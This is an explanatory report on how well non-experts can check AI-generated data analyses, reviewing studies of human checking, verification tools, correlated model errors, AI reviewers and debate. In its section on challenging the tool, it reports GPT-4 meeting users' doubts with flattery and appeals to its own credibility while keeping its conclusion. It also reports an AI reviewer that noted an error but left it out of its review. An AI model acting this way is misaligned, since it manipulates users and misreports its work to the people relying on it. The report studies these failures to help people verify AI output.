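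Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025) found in *The GenAI Wall Effect* that AI did more to close the gap for people in neighbouring occupations than for those in distant ones. It also helped more with planning the article than with writing it. The experiment was fairly small, with 78 employees according to Outsource Accelerator's *AI helps employees learn faster but hits an ‘expertise wall’*.

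In data analysis, the difference between planning and execution may well be reversed. Ma's novices had little trouble getting a finished program from the agent, but went wrong in deciding what it should predict. The finding about distance seems more likely to carry over. BCG's consultants started fairly close to data science, since they worked with figures every day and many already knew how to clean a table. The manager of a physiotherapy clinic starts further away, so the consultants' results may overstate how well she would do on the same tasks.

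## Whether non-experts find the errors in a finished analysis

The people in those experiments did the analysis themselves, or at least steered the tool. The clinic manager will often receive only a finished answer and have to decide whether to act on it. Researchers test how well people do this by showing them analyses with known faults and counting how many they find.

### Marketing professionals as checkers

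In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) ran the test closest to her situation. Their ten participants worked in marketing, sales or business development in the US or Britain. All had a degree and made decisions using marketing data at least once a month, and none had worked as a programmer or data scientist.

Each participant judged eight analyses of 27 weeks of sales and marketing data from an invented TV company. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, had written and run the code for the analyses. Participants saw only an explanation of each analysis's methods and results, which the researchers had edited where necessary to make it accurate and easy to follow.

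Virk and Liu took several steps to keep participants alert to errors. They showed a highlighted warning with every task that the AI often makes mistakes, some of them hard to notice. They paid the three best performers a $6 bonus on top of the $8 fee. Participants also had to restate the AI's method in their own words, so they couldn't skip the explanation.

| Task | Example of a flaw | What would reveal it |
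|---|---|---|
| Choose the model that best predicts sales | The answer gives the model's error as a figure of about 134 million, which is hard to interpret | Statistics or general critical thinking |
| Find the settings that maximise sales | The tool also "optimises" how often a competitor's ads appear online, which the company can't control | Knowledge of marketing |
| Estimate the gain from the best price between $800 and $1,200 | The tool tries only $1,000 | Statistics or general critical thinking |
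| Find what drives growth over several weeks | The tool compares each week's sales only with the same week's marketing | Statistics |
| Explain sudden peaks in sales | The tool ignores holidays | Knowledge of marketing |
| Estimate the effect of more promotions | The tool assumes that each extra promotion helps as much as the last | Statistics or knowledge of marketing |

*Six of the eight tasks, paraphrased from Virk and Liu.*

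The participants did not consistently find any of the flaws. Only one of the ten noticed many of them, and all ten missed some that were serious enough to lead to a bad decision.

Lack of statistical training explains only part of this. Most participants didn't object when the tool's explanation of peaks in sales left out holidays, although holidays matter a great deal in marketing. Nobody noticed that when the tool looked for the settings that would maximise sales, it searched only levels the company had already tried. It could therefore never recommend spending more on advertising than the company's past maximum, which is an obvious option to consider.

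Participants could also criticise technical material. Of the 79 flaws they found, 72% involved technical content and 33% involved marketing, with some involving both. Virk and Liu conclude that the difficulty is in applying what you know in an unfamiliar technical setting. For example, a marketing manager who always accounts for holidays in her own plans may not think of them while reading about correlations.

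People noticed faults in what the explanation said more often than they noticed omissions. One task was to devise new variables that might help predict sales, and nobody named a variable that the tool should have added. This fits the earlier finding that people learning a spreadsheet program mostly asked about things that had just happened on the screen. The shop manager may well miss the fault in the discount email analysis, because it is also an omission. The reply doesn't mention how the marketing team chose the recipients, so it makes no claim about this that the manager could question.

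Some criticisms were wrong. One manager thought the tool should have set aside more data for testing the model than for training it, when analysts normally do the opposite. Other people were satisfied with a flawed answer and reported no problems. A chief marketing officer wanted something concrete to look at, such as a chart, because without one "we're just supposed to trust the results".

### Laying out the steps

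Virk and Liu suspected that the tool's decisions were hard to spot in a paragraph of text, and that readers didn't realise there were alternatives. For a second survey, they recruited 18 people by the same criteria and laid the answers out as a series of steps. For half of each person's tasks, every step also listed two alternatives, such as another way of measuring the model's error.

The steps made a substantial difference to only one flaw, the failure to try any price except $1,000. Eight of the nine people who saw the steps alone noticed it, compared with five of ten in the first survey. When the answer also listed alternatives, only four of nine noticed it. Even if the layout made no difference, groups this small would show gaps this large roughly one time in seven. The researchers also looked at many flaws, and detection improved most for this one, so the evidence that steps help is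 weaker than eight out of nine suggests.

The alternatives had mixed effects. On three of the tasks, people found fewer flaws with them than with the steps alone, perhaps because the alternatives were technical and distracted people from simpler problems. On four others, people who saw alternatives found by far the most flaws. Those flaws had little to do with the alternatives, which may have made people think harder. Virk and Liu consider this early evidence.

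Some participants could tell that an alternative was better than what the tool had done, and others couldn't. Neither professional experience nor time spent on the task explained the difference. If that holds more widely, a manager can't make up for a lack of training just by spending more time reading the analysis.

The studies were small, covered one profession and used a model that is now old. They also hid the code, which made little difference to people who can't read code but meant that the studies didn't test whether participants would notice execution errors. Participants might have done better with data from their own company, but they also had a warning, a bonus and an edited explanation, none of which the clinic manager would normally get. No data scientists took the same test, so it doesn't show how much better people with training would have done.

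### How trained people check

In an early study of trained people, *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023) watched 22 professional analysts check analyses by an AI tool that showed its explanation, its code and the tables it had produced along the way. The analysts mainly checked either the procedure, by asking what the AI had done, or the data, by asking whether the values made sense. They often switched between the two, especially when something looked wrong.

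Gu and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented online seller who asks how many items bought in November were returned. The tool answers 5, the total number of units returned, but the seller wanted the number of different products, which was 2. He reads the explanation, skims the code and accepts the answer, and he learns of the mistake only when two colleagues get a different number. He could have found it by noticing that the code adds up a column of quantities. Without any programming, he could also have opened the table of November returns and seen that it had two rows.

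The practitioners interviewed for *Vibe Analysis* in autumn 2025 mostly relied on checks of the second kind:

| Way of checking | Practitioners who mentioned it (of 18) |
|---|---|
| Looking for visible errors | 8 |
| Checking a few data points | 5 |
| Checking summary figures, such as the lowest and highest values | 5 |
| Running the code themselves | 4 |
| Comparing the result with the raw data | 3 |
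| Having a language model check or test it | 3 |
| Reading the code | 2 |

Only two of these professionals mentioned reading the code. Many chart tools don't show it by default, and some of the professionals worked in programs such as Excel and couldn't have read it anyway. One professional said the most dangerous output is code or analysis that looks fine but is "slightly wrong".

The clinic manager could do several of the same checks, such as counting five patients' missed appointments by hand or comparing the total in the report with the number of rows in her file. These checks would reveal the duplicated appointments, and perhaps the 700 missing rows. But they would not reveal the flaw in the discount email analysis, because every figure in it is right. The interviews also record only what people said they did, and nobody tested how many errors their checks caught.

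Ma and colleagues tested this in a part of their study where participants worked without AI. The 20 professionals reviewed a flawed report on the link between employees' use of an AI assistant and how they worked with colleagues. Most of the faults they caught were ones the report stated openly. For example, 70% objected that the analysis left out everyone who hadn't adopted the assistant.

They almost never caught faults that required comparing a claim with its evidence. The report included correlations close to zero, such as −0.005, meaning the two variables were practically unrelated. The text next to them explained what a negative correlation would mean, as if there were one. None of the 20 noticed. A reader can find this kind of interpretation error without code, by checking each sentence against the number behind it and knowing roughly what that number means.

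In the same study, three of the eight experts and five of the twelve novices couldn't say after the main task whether the data recorded who had left the company, although this was in the instructions. If people overlook a dataset's central limitation when it is stated, they are unlikely to infer one that nobody mentions.

### What people say they do

People generally know that AI makes mistakes. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 American adults in May 2025. Seventy per cent said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 11% found its results very trustworthy. About 75% of those who answered a question about checking said they checked the output at least some of the time.

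One common way to check an answer was to compare it with other sources online. That works well for facts like the date of an election, but not for the share of a manager's own patients who missed their appointments, because the only source is the file she uploaded. People who carefully check AI answers in everyday life may therefore have no equivalent habit for data analysis.

Surveys of this kind also can't show whether people check well. *Using AI You Don't Trust* (2026), by Databox, a company that sells analytics software, surveyed more than 100 business users. Of these, 5% found all three errors planted in an AI summary, 25% found none, and 14% rejected a correct figure.

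### What makes people check less

A finished product may discourage questions. The *AI Fluency Index* (Anthropic, 2026) examined this in 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026. A language model recorded whether each conversation showed any of 11 behaviours, such as clarifying a goal or checking a fact. In about 12% of the conversations, Claude produced an "artifact", such as a document, a program or an interactive tool.

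When Claude was making something, people were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal and 13.4 points more likely to provide examples. But they were 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning.

Anthropic first suggests that people treat the result as finished because it looks finished. Its two other explanations are less worrying. Accuracy may matter less in some of these conversations, such as when someone is designing the layout of an app. Or people may check the result elsewhere, by running the program or showing a draft to a colleague, which the conversation wouldn't record. The differences are also modest, and the index isn't specifically about data analysis. Its findings are consistent with the idea that polished results make people less careful, but they can't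 establish this.

Long and dense answers may have a similar effect. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), people evaluated chatbots' answers over three rounds with different tasks. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on how fluent and well organised an answer was, and they missed well-written errors. They also often confused correctness with other qualities, such as relevance and consistency. The study used general questions rather than data analyses. Fatigue, or a change in the scoring method between rounds, could explain some of the shift.

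In Ma and colleagues' study, people who trusted AI more before the session tended to be more confident in their results afterwards (a correlation of 0.68), but their work was no better. Even the most sceptical participant, a designer, said she could not "really pick out issues" in the agent's output but would keep reading. Her analysis scored 38% for validity, below the novices' average of 50%.

### Arguing with the tool

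Someone who doubts a result can ask the tool to justify it, but this may have worked badly with earlier models, according to a study by researchers at MIT, Harvard and Warwick. The study included 244 consultants, according to *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026). Walsh reports in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* that the researchers examined the conversations of 72 employees of Boston Consulting Group, which also hosted the trial in the previous section. The consultants used GPT-4, a 2023 model, to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. All 72 had tried to validate what GPT-4 told them.

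The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and sorted GPT-4's replies by the kind of persuasion they contained. When a consultant first questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 typically added more statistics to support it. If the consultant persisted, GPT-4 apologised, flattered the consultant and promised to be more careful, but kept the same conclusion. Under further questioning, it used a wider mix of arguments and appealed to its own credibility and its partnership with the consultant. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

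A consultant who asked for reasons therefore got more reasons, whether or not the recommendation was sound. Someone with no training would find it hard to see that the extra figures add nothing. The researchers advise people to check facts outside the chat and to ask for neutral, academic answers. They also want companies to have separate AI systems criticise the output.

The study describes what GPT-4 wrote when challenged, but Walsh's account doesn't say how many consultants changed their minds as a result. The study also didn't compare GPT-4 with a model that answered challenges more plainly. Newer models may well behave differently, and some give in too easily, like the one described earlier that cast doubt on a real effect when asked for brutal criticism.

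More specific questions should be more useful than asking whether the tool is sure, because the user can check the replies against something outside the chat. For example, the clinic manager can ask how many appointments the analysis used and compare the number with her file.

### Tools that show their working

Virk and Liu's participants had only prose to work from. Other researchers have built tools that show an analysis in a form people can inspect and change. These tools could help people find more errors, or only make them feel better about the result.

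*ColDeco* (2023) describes a spreadsheet tool for people who don't read code. *Co-audit* (2023) explains it with a program that should build a person's initials from their first, middle and last names. The user can split the calculation into helper columns to see at which stage a result goes wrong. One column shows only the first two initials, next to a description in plain words. The tool also picks out a few rows that may need a closer look. A row with no middle name would be a good candidate, since many programs would get it wrong.

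In a trial, 24 people used ColDeco to check programs written by a language model, and found each of its features useful. Virk and Liu cite ColDeco as a sign that displays like it help people diagnose errors better than text does. It suits calculations that work row by row, because the user can see the right answer for a single row, but looking at one customer can't show whether the discount email worked.

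Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, measured errors more directly. They compared three tools:

- A chat tool did the whole task at once and then accepted follow-up requests.
- A "stepwise" tool stopped after each step and showed its assumptions and code, which the user could edit.
- A "phasewise" tool showed all its assumptions first, then a plan, then the code, and the user could edit each of them.

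The 18 participants regularly analysed data in the programming language Python, so they were not novices. Each did two tasks with each tool. The researchers had altered the data so that the AI failed every task unless someone intervened. For example, when asked for the top-rated products by Nivea, the AI overlooked the company's sub-brands. Participants knew they were responsible for finding the AI's mistakes.

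Even so, over 108 attempts, participants said 31 times that they had finished when errors remained, and each time the experimenter gave them a hint. They needed 13 hints with the chat tool, 10 with the phasewise tool and 8 with the stepwise one, but differences of this size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.61). Participants did report that the two new tools gave them significantly more control and made checking easier.

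The stepwise tool may reduce missed errors, and the experiment may have been too small to show it. But the experiment showed much more clearly that people felt checking was easier than that they checked better. A company that tests such a feature only by asking users whether they like it could wrongly conclude that it helps them find errors.

Some participants explained why editable assumptions might help. One described just going along with the chat tool's fixed assumptions instead of being critical of them. Others preferred the chat tool because it demanded less thought. All of them still relied heavily on reading code, which the clinic manager can't do.

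Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026), researchers at Microsoft, tested a "Plan Mode" for an AI agent in Excel in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*. Before it changes anything, the agent asks clarifying questions and shows a plan of up to seven short steps, which the user can edit. The 24 participants used spreadsheets at least weekly and knew how formulas work. Each did one task with Plan Mode and one without. The tasks included drawing up a household budget and choosing a holiday from a large table.

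Most people preferred Plan Mode, but their finished spreadsheets differed little. Only 10 of the 24 made any change to the first plan, and two edited it directly on the screen, although 14 praised the ability to edit it. They were much more willing to answer the agent's questions, directly answering 88 of 99. It may be easier to answer a question about your own budget than to find fault with a sensible-looking plan, or the answers may have already made the plan good enough. These tasks depended on personal taste and had no right answer, so the study can't show whether a plan helps people catch errors.

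*TableTalk* (2025), an earlier study, suggests that spreadsheet users rarely look for errors unprompted. It compared an agent that builds a spreadsheet in stages with a more ordinary AI tool. Participants did very little testing with either, and evaluators later found faulty formulas in spreadsheets from both.

These studies suggest that tools help users more by showing them something specific and familiar than by giving them a well-organised list of statistical steps, which is mostly more to read. The clinic manager, for example, can use what she knows to check the row for a patient she remembers or to answer a question about what a blank means.

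### How much a check is worth

The value of checking depends on how often the tool is wrong as well as on how good the checker is. Let *e* be the share of the tool's analyses that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong analyses that the user rejects, and *f* the share of sound analyses that she rejects by mistake. She then accepts a share e(1 − d) of all analyses although they are wrong, and a share (1 − e)(1 − f) that are sound. Among the analyses she accepts, the share that are wrong is:

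e(1 − d) / [e(1 − d) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

Suppose the tool is wrong 20% of the time, and the manager rejects 30% of the wrong analyses and 10% of the sound ones. These values are only illustrative, because nobody has measured them for ordinary users with their own data. Over 200 analyses, they give the following results:

| | Wrong but accepted | Sound and accepted | Share of accepted analyses that are wrong |
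|---|---|---|---|
| She accepts everything | 40 | 160 | 20% |
| She checks (e = 20%, d = 30%, f = 10%) | 28 | 144 | 16% |
| She spots twice as many errors (d = 60%) | 16 | 144 | 10% |
| The tool improves instead (e = 5%) | 7 | 171 | 4% |

Her checking lowers the share of wrong results from 20% to only 16%. Doubling her ability to spot errors would lower it to 10%, but none of the layouts and tools described above has reliably achieved that large an improvement. If her checking stayed the same but the tool was wrong only 5% of the time, the share would fall to 4%. To reach 4% with the original tool, she would have to reject about 85% of its wrong analyses.

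She might catch a smaller share of a better tool's errors, because the remaining ones could be subtler. But even if she rejected only 10% of the improved tool's wrong analyses, 5% of the analyses she accepted would be wrong, still far below 16%.

The formula also shows why general suspicion doesn't help. If a user rejects 30% of wrong analyses and 30% of sound ones, the share of errors among the results she accepts is the same as if she had accepted everything, and she has lost 30% of the sound work. That share falls only to the extent that she rejects wrong analyses more often than sound ones.

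Researchers rarely measure both how often reviewers reject errors and how often they reject correct results. *EduPanel* (2026) measured both in another field, by having experts review an AI system's judgements of teaching videos. The experts disagreed with 44% of the errors that the researchers had planted and with 10% of the correct judgements. If the manager did as well as these experts, about 13% of the analyses she accepted from the original tool would be wrong.

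False alarms can also lead people to stop checking. In the illustration, the manager rejects 12 wrong analyses and 16 sound ones, so more than half of her objections are mistaken. With the improved tool, she would reject 3 wrong analyses and 19 sound ones. After a few weeks, she could reasonably conclude that checking wastes her time, and stop.

The value of *d* can also vary widely between errors. Eight of nine people noticed that the tool had tried only one price, once they could see the steps, but nobody noticed that it had ignored higher spending on advertising. For an analysis like that of the discount email, *d* may be close to zero for anyone who doesn't know how the marketing team chose the recipients. If all of the tool's errors were like that and the manager still rejected 10% of its sound analyses, checking would raise the share of wrong results among those she accepted from 20%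 to about 22%.

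## What non-experts can rely on when they cannot check the work

People often depend on work they can't check. Few patients could redo a surgeon's diagnosis, and few drivers could tell whether a mechanic replaced the right part, but most have some way of deciding whom to believe. The clinic manager needs a similar way to decide whether to trust her AI tool, because studying its output more closely would remove only a small share of the errors.

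### How a novice can choose between experts

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers how a novice without time to become an expert can decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. Goldman thinks novices can sometimes have good reasons to trust an expert, whereas the philosopher John Hardwig had argued that a lay person's trust is necessarily blind. The paper examines five kinds of evidence a novice might use: the experts' arguments, agreement by other experts, credentials, signs of interest or bias, and track record. The clinic manager usually has one tool rather than two rival experts, but the same kinds of evidence are relevant to whether to believe it.

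An argument helps directly if the novice can follow it, but most steps in a technical argument are claims that only experts can judge. The novice may still notice that one of two experts answers every objection while the other never does, and infer that the first probably knows more. Goldman accepts this as some evidence but warns against relying on quick, smooth replies, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give those too. Language models give such replies whether they are right or wrong, so the replies are even weaker evidence of knowledge when they come from an AI tool than when they come from a person.

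Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement, since a degree shows that other experts approve of someone's knowledge and methods. The closest equivalent for an AI tool is a benchmark score, which is informative only about tasks like those in the benchmark. Lee tested AI agents whose database queries ran properly, which would improve their scores on many benchmarks, but they reached the right business answer on only 27.5% to 30% of tasks. Lee's tasks include many traps, so the rate on ordinary questions should be higher. Still, a buyer who saw only that the queries ran would not have known that most of the answers were wrong.

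Interests are often the easiest of the five for a novice to find out about. Goldman cites a study of new cancer drugs in which 38% of reports with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. AI companies have an interest in satisfied users, and their critics can have interests too. Bock, who argues in *The trap of data analysis* that general-purpose AI can't yet safely replace serious analysis, runs a company that sells analysis software. Knowing about these interests helps a reader weigh general claims about AI, but it doesn't help the manager much with a particular answer, because the company that sells her the tool has the same interest whether the answer is right or wrong.

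That leaves agreement and track record, which take longer to assess. Goldman thought track record might be the novice's best evidence, but called his overall conclusion "decidedly mixed". A later reply, *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, is more pessimistic. It agrees that novices have little hope of settling a technical question themselves, and doubts that judging the experts instead will reliably give them a better justified view.

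### When two tools give the same answer

Asking a second AI takes a minute and costs almost nothing. Suppose the manager puts yes-or-no questions to two tools, and each is wrong on 20% of them. What their agreement is worth depends on whether they are wrong on the same questions:

| Out of 100 questions | Independent errors | Same mistake on 15 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 75 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 15 |
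| They disagree | 32 | 10 |
| Share of agreed answers that are wrong | 4 of 68 (6%) | 15 of 90 (17%) |

If the tools' errors are independent, agreement between the tools cuts the risk of error from 20% to 6%. With the shared mistakes, agreement cuts the risk only to 17%. The tools also agree more often, so the manager is reassured more often by weaker evidence.

Goldman worked out the general condition. A second opinion adds something only if:

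P(second agrees | first is right) > P(second agrees | first is wrong)

In the independent case, these chances are 80% and 20%, so agreement multiplies the odds that the first tool is right by 80/20 = 4, raising them from 4:1 to 16:1. In the other case, the chances are 75/80 = 94% and 15/20 = 75%, so agreement multiplies the odds by only 1.25, raising them to 5:1.

A second opinion adds no evidence if its source is as likely to agree when the first opinion is wrong as when it is right, however reliable that source is. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. They are right as often as he is, but even a thousand of them agreeing with him adds no evidence that he is right. Another philosopher, John Pollock, suggested that a novice could assume experts formed their opinions independently unless there was evidence against it. Goldman disagreed, because people in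 the same field have usually learned from the same sources. This applies at least as strongly to language models, since their developers train them on much of the same text.

### How often different models make the same mistake

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 freely downloadable models judge whether claims were true or false. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share of questions on which both are wrong is:

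p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)]

For two tools that are each wrong 20% of the time, this comes to 0.04 + 0.16ρ. The shared mistakes in the example correspond to a correlation of about 0.69. Gorbett and his co-authors measured an average correlation of about 0.25 for models' written answers to false claims. At that level, both tools would be wrong on 8% of questions, and about 11% of the answers they agreed on would be wrong, roughly midway between the two cases in the table. Some pairs did much worse. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false.

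Choosing tools from different companies may help less than people expect. When Gorbett and colleagues read models' verdicts from their internal activity instead of their text, errors were less correlated between models from different families than between models from the same family (0.26 compared with 0.36). But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly under a second method of reading the verdicts. The accuracy of each model mattered more than whether the two came from the same family.

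Agreement between models should be more reassuring when a question has many possible answers, because independent mistakes would seldom match, but models' mistakes match surprisingly often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on one set of questions, compared with 33% for random choice. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when the models came from different companies.

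Adding more models doesn't remove the problem of shared errors. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on the same 5.2% of problems in a mathematics test, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors in three models' forecasts had an average correlation of 0.77. Human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3.

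Asking one model the same question repeatedly is an even weaker check. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which models answered each graduate-level science question 50 times. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. GPT-4.1 is an old model and the questions were difficult, so the figure overstates the risk for a routine spreadsheet task, but it shows that a model can give consistent answers that are often wrong.

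The evidence from data work is more encouraging. *SALUS* (2026) tested four leading AI agents on the same database query tasks. Any two disagreed on 30% to 37% of tasks, and all four agreed on only about half. A manager who tried a second tool would therefore often get a different number, which would at least warn her that something needs to be resolved. Some disagreements probably come from vague requests rather than errors, and finding those is useful too.

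The other studies tested facts, reasoning and forecasts, not complete analyses of a user's file. When a formulation error depends on a missing fact, nearly all tools may make the same error. If the online shop's file doesn't record customer type, any number of competent tools could report that the discount email doubled purchases. In Goldman's terms, the second tool is then as likely to agree with the first when the first is wrong as when it is right. The manager can make the second opinion more independent by starting a new chat without the first answer, and by describing how the team chose the recipients and what she plans to do. The extra information probably matters more than switching tools.

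### Having an AI review the analysis

A user can also give a second tool the finished analysis and ask it to find faults, rather than ask for its own answer. Research on this mostly concerns scientific papers, and some of it is encouraging. In *PRISM* (2026), the most thorough AI reviewer found 64% of the critical flaws identified by all the reviewers combined, while human reviews found 31%. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They noted that AI reviewers had caught statistical problems that the human reviewers missed, including one in how a paper filled in missing data.

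The study most relevant to data analysis, *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (Lee, Szegda and colleagues, 2026), tested four versions of an AI reviewer, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 72 time-series projects by graduate students at the University of Michigan. The AI reviewers could read and run the students' code. Fellow students had already reviewed each project, and the course instructor had checked their comments.

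The AI reviewers were good at finding code that ran without errors but computed the wrong thing. They found data in reverse date order, observations that a program had silently dropped, and an analysis run on simulated data instead of real data. People had missed many of these. But the AI reviewers raised only 32% to 36% of the issues that people had found. Of the 271 human comments that all four AI reviewers missed, 28% were about what a result meant and 29% were about the argument, including whether the model suited the question. Giving the AI a checklist changed which faults it emphasised but didn't clearly raise the overall share of faults it found.

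AI reviewers did best on what this report calls execution errors and worst on interpretation and formulation errors. This makes them less useful to the clinic manager, because many tools already catch some execution errors by rerunning the code. The comparison is rough because another AI matched the two sets of comments, and nobody checked all the faults that only the AI reviewers reported.

In tests, AI reviewers also miss many planted errors. *ProReviewer* (2026) reports on 115 papers that each contained one deliberate error in a finding, a result or a conclusion. The best AI reviewer mentioned 27% of the errors. It often overlooked numbers that didn't match and mistakes about what caused what. It sometimes recorded the error in its working notes but left it out of the review, so a user who read only the review would not have learned about it.

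In *I Asked ChatGPT to Analyze 3 Datasets. It Made the Same Mistakes*, Rosidi (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Terra for the average delivery time of an online shop's orders, and it answered 2.6 days. It had counted from the day the parcel left the warehouse. The average from the day of the order, which is how long customers wait, was 6.09 days. Rosidi then handed answers back for the kind of review an office worker might request, telling the model that the numbers were going to executives and that it should verify everything. One review corrected a row count but approved a conclusion that was backwards. Another invented a correction that made a right answer wrong. The test covered only a handful of questions on three small files, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen.

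A lay person also has trouble using the criticisms. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) asked six models to review statistical claims for problems, and all six criticised every valid claim. If a reviewer objects to everything, the manager cannot use its objections to tell sound work from faulty work. She would do better to ask for the most serious fault and what evidence would show that it is real, although nobody seems to have tested whether that wording helps.

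Narrower reviews look more promising. *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (2026) compared ways of telling whether a database query is right. Agreement among repeated attempts was a weak sign of correctness. A separate AI verifier did better because it could compare the question with the calculation in the query, and two different verifiers together did better than either alone. The manager can make a similar comparison by asking the tool to describe in one plain sentence what it calculated. In Rosidi's test, the description "the average number of days from shipping to delivery" would have revealed the problem to anyone who wanted to know how long customers wait.

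### Letting two AIs argue

Debate is a more elaborate way to use a second AI. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a less informed judge picks one. Researchers developed debate to help people supervise AI systems that know more than they do, so the judge is in much the same position as the clinic manager.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this with 507 people across five experiments. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about little-known developments in science and technology, and each judge read one debate. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. Judges chose the right answer 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after it. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, right or wrong, accuracy changed little, from 51.3% to 48.8%.

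Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would have been right half the time. Debate raised these judges' accuracy from below that level to a little above it. A weighted vote among several judges did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate also made people harder to mislead about COVID-19. Among judges with mainstream views, those who read a debate switched from a right answer to a wrong one 8.6% of the time, compared with 22.9% for those who heard from a single adviser.

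Replacing the human judge with a weaker AI doesn't reliably work. In Carro and colleagues' tests, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9% with debate, though the fall could be due to chance.

Other experiments also found no benefit for people. In *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), 192 people answered difficult questions with help from GPT-3.5, an early model. The model alone was right 75% of the time, and people who chatted with it were right 69% of the time. People who also saw a short argument for each answer were right 73% of the time, which was no better than accepting the model's answer.

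In the main experiment, 106 freelancers had several weeks to judge GPT-4's answers to questions on law, surgery and translation, and could research them online. Half of them also received questions from GPT-4 about what to look up, but this made no overall difference. Both groups became more confident in the AI's answers after doing research, even when those answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that some earlier successes came from people who answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. That is sensible, but it can't catch the model's errors on anything the person doesn't know.

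These results are compatible if debate helps only under certain conditions. *When does debate help a weak judge?* recommends finding out whether the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and whether the judge verifies criticisms or just takes the critic's word for them.

None of these debates concerned a data analysis, but the method could help the shop manager in one way. An AI that has to argue that the email did nothing must find another explanation for the gap, and the choice of recipients is an obvious candidate. She could then ask the marketing team how it chose them and verify the answer without any statistics. If the debate is about which standard error to use, however, she can again judge only by which side argues more eloquently.

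### Testing the tool on known answers

Goldman argues that novices can use track records to judge experts because the answers to some technical questions become easy to check later. Most people can't calculate whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can look up and see. A person who repeatedly gets such predictions right must have some expertise, and a novice can recognise this without understanding the method. But Goldman also thinks that novices rarely know an expert's record. A juror, for example, can't investigate the expert witnesses.

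The clinic manager has an advantage over the juror because she can create a track record for the tool. She may have last year's annual report, a tax return or an analysis by a consultant she trusted. In a new chat, she can give the tool the files and questions behind that work, without the answers, and see how often it gets them right.

A few successes prove little. A tool with an error rate of *e* gets *n* independent questions right in a row with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If it is wrong 20% of the time, it has an 11% chance of passing ten questions and about a 1% chance of passing twenty:

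0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11 and 0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.01

Twenty right answers would therefore be fairly strong evidence against an error rate that high. They would not show that the tool is nearly perfect, because a tool with a 5% error rate would still get all twenty right about 36% of the time.

The record also applies only to similar questions. Known answers are mostly totals, counts and averages, so a tool could get every one right and still mistake a difference between patients for the effect of a reminder. Similarly, *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* found that AI verifiers trained on past questions and answers worked well on the same databases but were much less reliable on new ones. Companies also replace their models often, so a record from March may describe a model that is no longer available by October. The manager could keep her test questions and rerun them after each update.

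Forecasts let a non-expert check the tool on some questions that old reports can't cover. If the tool estimates how many patients will miss appointments next month, she can compare the estimate with what happens. One forecast could be right by luck, but a year of monthly forecasts would be better evidence, particularly if she compares them with a simple rule such as "the same as last month".

For questions about cause and effect, a small experiment is better than either. The shop manager could choose customers at random, send the next email to half of them and compare purchases. If the email really raised the purchase rate from 21% to 42%, about 80 customers in each group would give her an 80% chance of getting a statistically significant result. She could do this without judging the original analysis, and it would expose the formulation error that most other checks miss. So few customers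 are enough only because the claimed effect is so large. To detect a rise of two or three percentage points, she would need thousands.

### Checks open to anyone

*Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls a wrong answer with no error message a silent failure, and argues that tools should check each important step as they go. Users can do some of this checking themselves by comparing results with figures they already trust. The manager can check the number of appointments against her booking system, and the shop manager can check total sales against the accounts.

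Non-experts can also easily check whether an analysis's written conclusion matches its numbers. Bertran and colleagues found that in under 1% of their runs, the AI analyst misreported the direction of its own result, for example by claiming support for a hypothesis when the estimate pointed the other way. Their AI auditor didn't catch these errors consistently, but a simple rule that compared the sign of the estimate with the prediction did. A lay reader can apply the same rule once the AI tool has explained what a positive number means.

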